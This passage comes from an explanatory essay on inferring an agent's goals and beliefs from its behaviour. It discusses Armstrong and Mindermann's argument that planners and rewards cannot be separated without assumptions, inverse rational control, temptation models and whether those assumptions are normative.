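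The amount meant by "slightly longer" depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true pair is written as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a reasonable language, in which simple operations have short programs. They also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length wouldn't rule out the indifferent pair.

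They also argue, but do not prove, that the true pair is more complicated than the contrived ones. A true description of someone would have to include the strength of each of her biases. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Deciding which of a person's choices are mistakes also requires information that her policy doesn't contain, and people from different cultures explain the same behavior differently.

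This part is easier to doubt. If a household weighs the price of a store against the danger, the shortest program for its policy probably contains that calculation, because a formula takes less space than a list of what the household does at every price. The indifferent pair would then contain the same calculation inside its planner. An observer who looked for the shortest program would learn how the household decides but mislabel the parts, and he needs the right labels to know what the household wants.

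Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem of labels with a game of poker. Alice holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls instead of folding. She may want the money and infer from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win big, and infer from his confidence that he probably will. The second explanation reverses both her goal and her belief. To tell from the procedure in her head whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's confidence, we would need to know what each part of the procedure stood for.

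One could also run an information test by showing her Bob's cards. If he had the winning pair and she still called, she presumably wanted him to win. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that we could tell what she wanted in practice by watching her in such situations, but say we would already be making large assumptions about her.

The same applies to the households. A household's policy includes what it does after it hears the true figure, so an indifferent planner could store until it hears "0.02" and then stop. We can use the information and guarantee tests to tell a wrong belief from an unusual value only if we assume the household is trying, however clumsily, to get what it wants.

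### What added assumptions can recover

Sometimes the goal is fairly obvious. Rawat and Rust report a study of professional tennis servers by Anderson and colleagues (2025), including Rust. The economists assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. By also limiting the form her beliefs could take, they could infer how she thought the direction of her serve affected her chance of winning. They argue that players serve less well than they could because their beliefs are distorted.

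An observer could do the same with the pessimistic household. If he knew that a shortage costs it 100 and saw it stop storing at a price of 15, he could infer that it puts the chance of a shortage at 0.15. But this inference depends on knowing the household's goal accurately. A server who avoids her best serve, for example, may be resting her shoulder or saving a surprise for a more important point.

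Watching an agent in more than one environment can also help. Cao and colleagues (2021), whom Rawat and Rust cite, proved that two environments are enough to identify an agent's rewards, apart from a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. In the earlier example, the arrival of the mice changes the environment. The two observers disagree about what the household will do then, so its next choice will prove at least one of them wrong.

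This still requires the observer to know what the agent believes in each environment. Suppose the pessimistic household moves to a valley where the real chance of a shortage is 0.30, but still believes it is 0.15 and so still stops storing at a price of 15. An observer who assumes that its beliefs are correct must now infer that it counts a shortage as a loss of 50, when he inferred 750 before the move. Its values could have changed, but a fifteenfold drop suggests that its beliefs don't match the facts. So a second environment can expose a false assumption about beliefs if the agent's values are fairly stable.

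Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, try to infer an agent's wrong beliefs and its values together. They simulated an animal that forages at two boxes, where food appears and disappears. A colour on each box hints at whether it contains food, but the animal has to press a button to find out. The animal has mistaken beliefs about the boxes. At the first box, for example, food appears with probability 0.15 per step and disappears with probability 0.05, but the animal believes the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.10. Each press reduces the animal's reward by 0.3 times the value of a piece of food.

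The researchers inferred fairly accurately, from 5,000 steps of behavior, what the animal believed and how strongly it disliked certain actions. They assumed that it understood how the task worked, except perhaps for numbers such as how quickly food returned, and that it planned almost perfectly given its beliefs. Under those assumptions, a wrong belief and a strong dislike should affect behavior somewhat differently. An animal that thinks food returns quickly should go back to an emptied box sooner, while one that dislikes pressing the button should press less often at both boxes.

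Wu and colleagues' estimates seem to have overstated both the simulated animal's hope of finding food and its reluctance to press the button, and these errors partly offset each other. When they simulated a second animal with the estimated beliefs and costs, it behaved much like the original. Beliefs were hard to tell from values with this method even though the original animal satisfied the method's assumptions, and real animals may not.

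Researchers have found mistaken expectations in real animals too. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, studied monkeys that used a brain-machine interface, which turns brain activity into movement. About 65% of the monkeys' movement errors came from a mismatch between how the interface worked and how their brains seemed to expect it to work. As with the tennis players, researchers had to know the goal to tell which movements were errors.

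### Doughnuts, temptation and false beliefs

People also make mistakes in planning. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) point out that an observer who treats these mistakes as random will interpret a persistent one as a preference. The observer might conclude that someone who smokes every day but wishes she could quit doesn't really want to quit.

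Their model allows for false beliefs and for temptation. To represent temptation, they multiply a reward that comes after a delay of *d* by

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1 and *d* is in days, 110 dollars tomorrow counts as only 55 today, so the agent would rather have 100 dollars now. But 110 dollars in 31 days counts as 3.44, while 100 dollars in 30 days counts as 3.23. The agent therefore plans to wait for the larger sum and changes its mind when the thirtieth day comes.

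In one example, a man takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop and goes in. He may have overestimated his self-control. In another, he takes a longer route to the café, past a noodle shop that is closed. He may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or he may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The model calculates how probable each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs and impatience is, given the route.

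Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judgement. When 120 people knew that the man was well informed and had seen him choose the café before, they rated explanations involving temptation highest. Another 71 people didn't know how well informed he was and wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and simple preferences came ahead of temptation in their answers, as they did in the model.

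In the third experiment, 50 people saw the man eat doughnuts twice and go to the café once, by the longer route. Of these, 54% thought he preferred the café, and the model gave this a probability of 59%. A version of the model that did not account for temptation inferred that he preferred doughnuts.

The two figures are hard to compare. If everyone had thought there was a 59% chance that he preferred the café, and had given the likelier answer, all 50 would have chosen the café. The 54% also has a margin of error of 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. The man was only a path on a map, so he had no actual preferences to check the answers against. The experiments are good evidence that people use false beliefs and temptation to explain behavior, but not that their explanations are correct. Evans and colleagues want future work to find a standard other than human judgement.

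### Are the assumptions evidence or value judgements?

Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions an observer needs "normative". They compare inferring what someone wants from what she does with inferring what ought to be from what is, which Hume rejected. People often agree about who is behaving irrationally, so they must share some of these assumptions. On this view, they can't have learned them from observation alone.

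The comparison with Hume seems too strong. There is a fact about what the pessimistic household wants, even if we can't prove it from the household's behaviour. The prior that light comes from above also goes beyond what a picture shows, but nobody would call it a value judgement, because anyone can touch the shape and check.

Researchers can sometimes check an inference about goals by assigning the goal. In *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, researchers told people which of two objectives to pursue and found that they could identify the objective from people's behaviour. They then used the same signs to infer what monkeys were trying to do. This assumes that monkeys and people with the same objective behave alike, which could be false, but it isn't a judgement about what monkeys ought to want.

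Successful predictions count as evidence too. Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which economists fitted a model to people who hadn't received a treatment and accurately predicted how the treated group would behave. The observer who assumed the pessimistic household's beliefs were correct would have failed such a test when the town published the true figure. But no prediction can rule out the explanation that a household longs for shortages and plans perversely, because such a household behaves exactly like the sensible one.

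The meaning of "want" may be enough to rule out the perverse household. Some philosophers hold that a person's wants are whatever makes the best sense of her conduct. They could say that someone who reliably works to prevent shortages doesn't want them, and that anyone who says she does is misusing the word. If they are right, we can reject the perverse household without further evidence or a value judgement.

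Values matter in deciding which of a person's conflicting choices express what he wants. Evans and colleagues treat the man's undiscounted utility as his preference, so they count the doughnut as a mistake. Another observer could predict every step he takes just as well, yet say that he prefers the café from a distance and the doughnut up close, and that neither preference is more truly his. Infante and colleagues see Joe's choice between cake and fruit this way.

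*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) explicitly separates the normative factors that researchers impose from the descriptive factors that they learn from behavior. Under this division, researchers could learn how steeply the man discounts the future, but whether that makes the doughnut a mistake depends on the standard they impose.

Armstrong and Mindermann raise a similar problem with manipulative advertising. Suppose a woman sees an advertisement and buys the product. One observer says she now wants it, and another says the advertisement overrode what she wanted. If she regrets the purchase a month later, that supports the second observer. If she is still delighted with it, both observers can explain why, and they disagree about whether a desire an advertiser gave her counts as her own.
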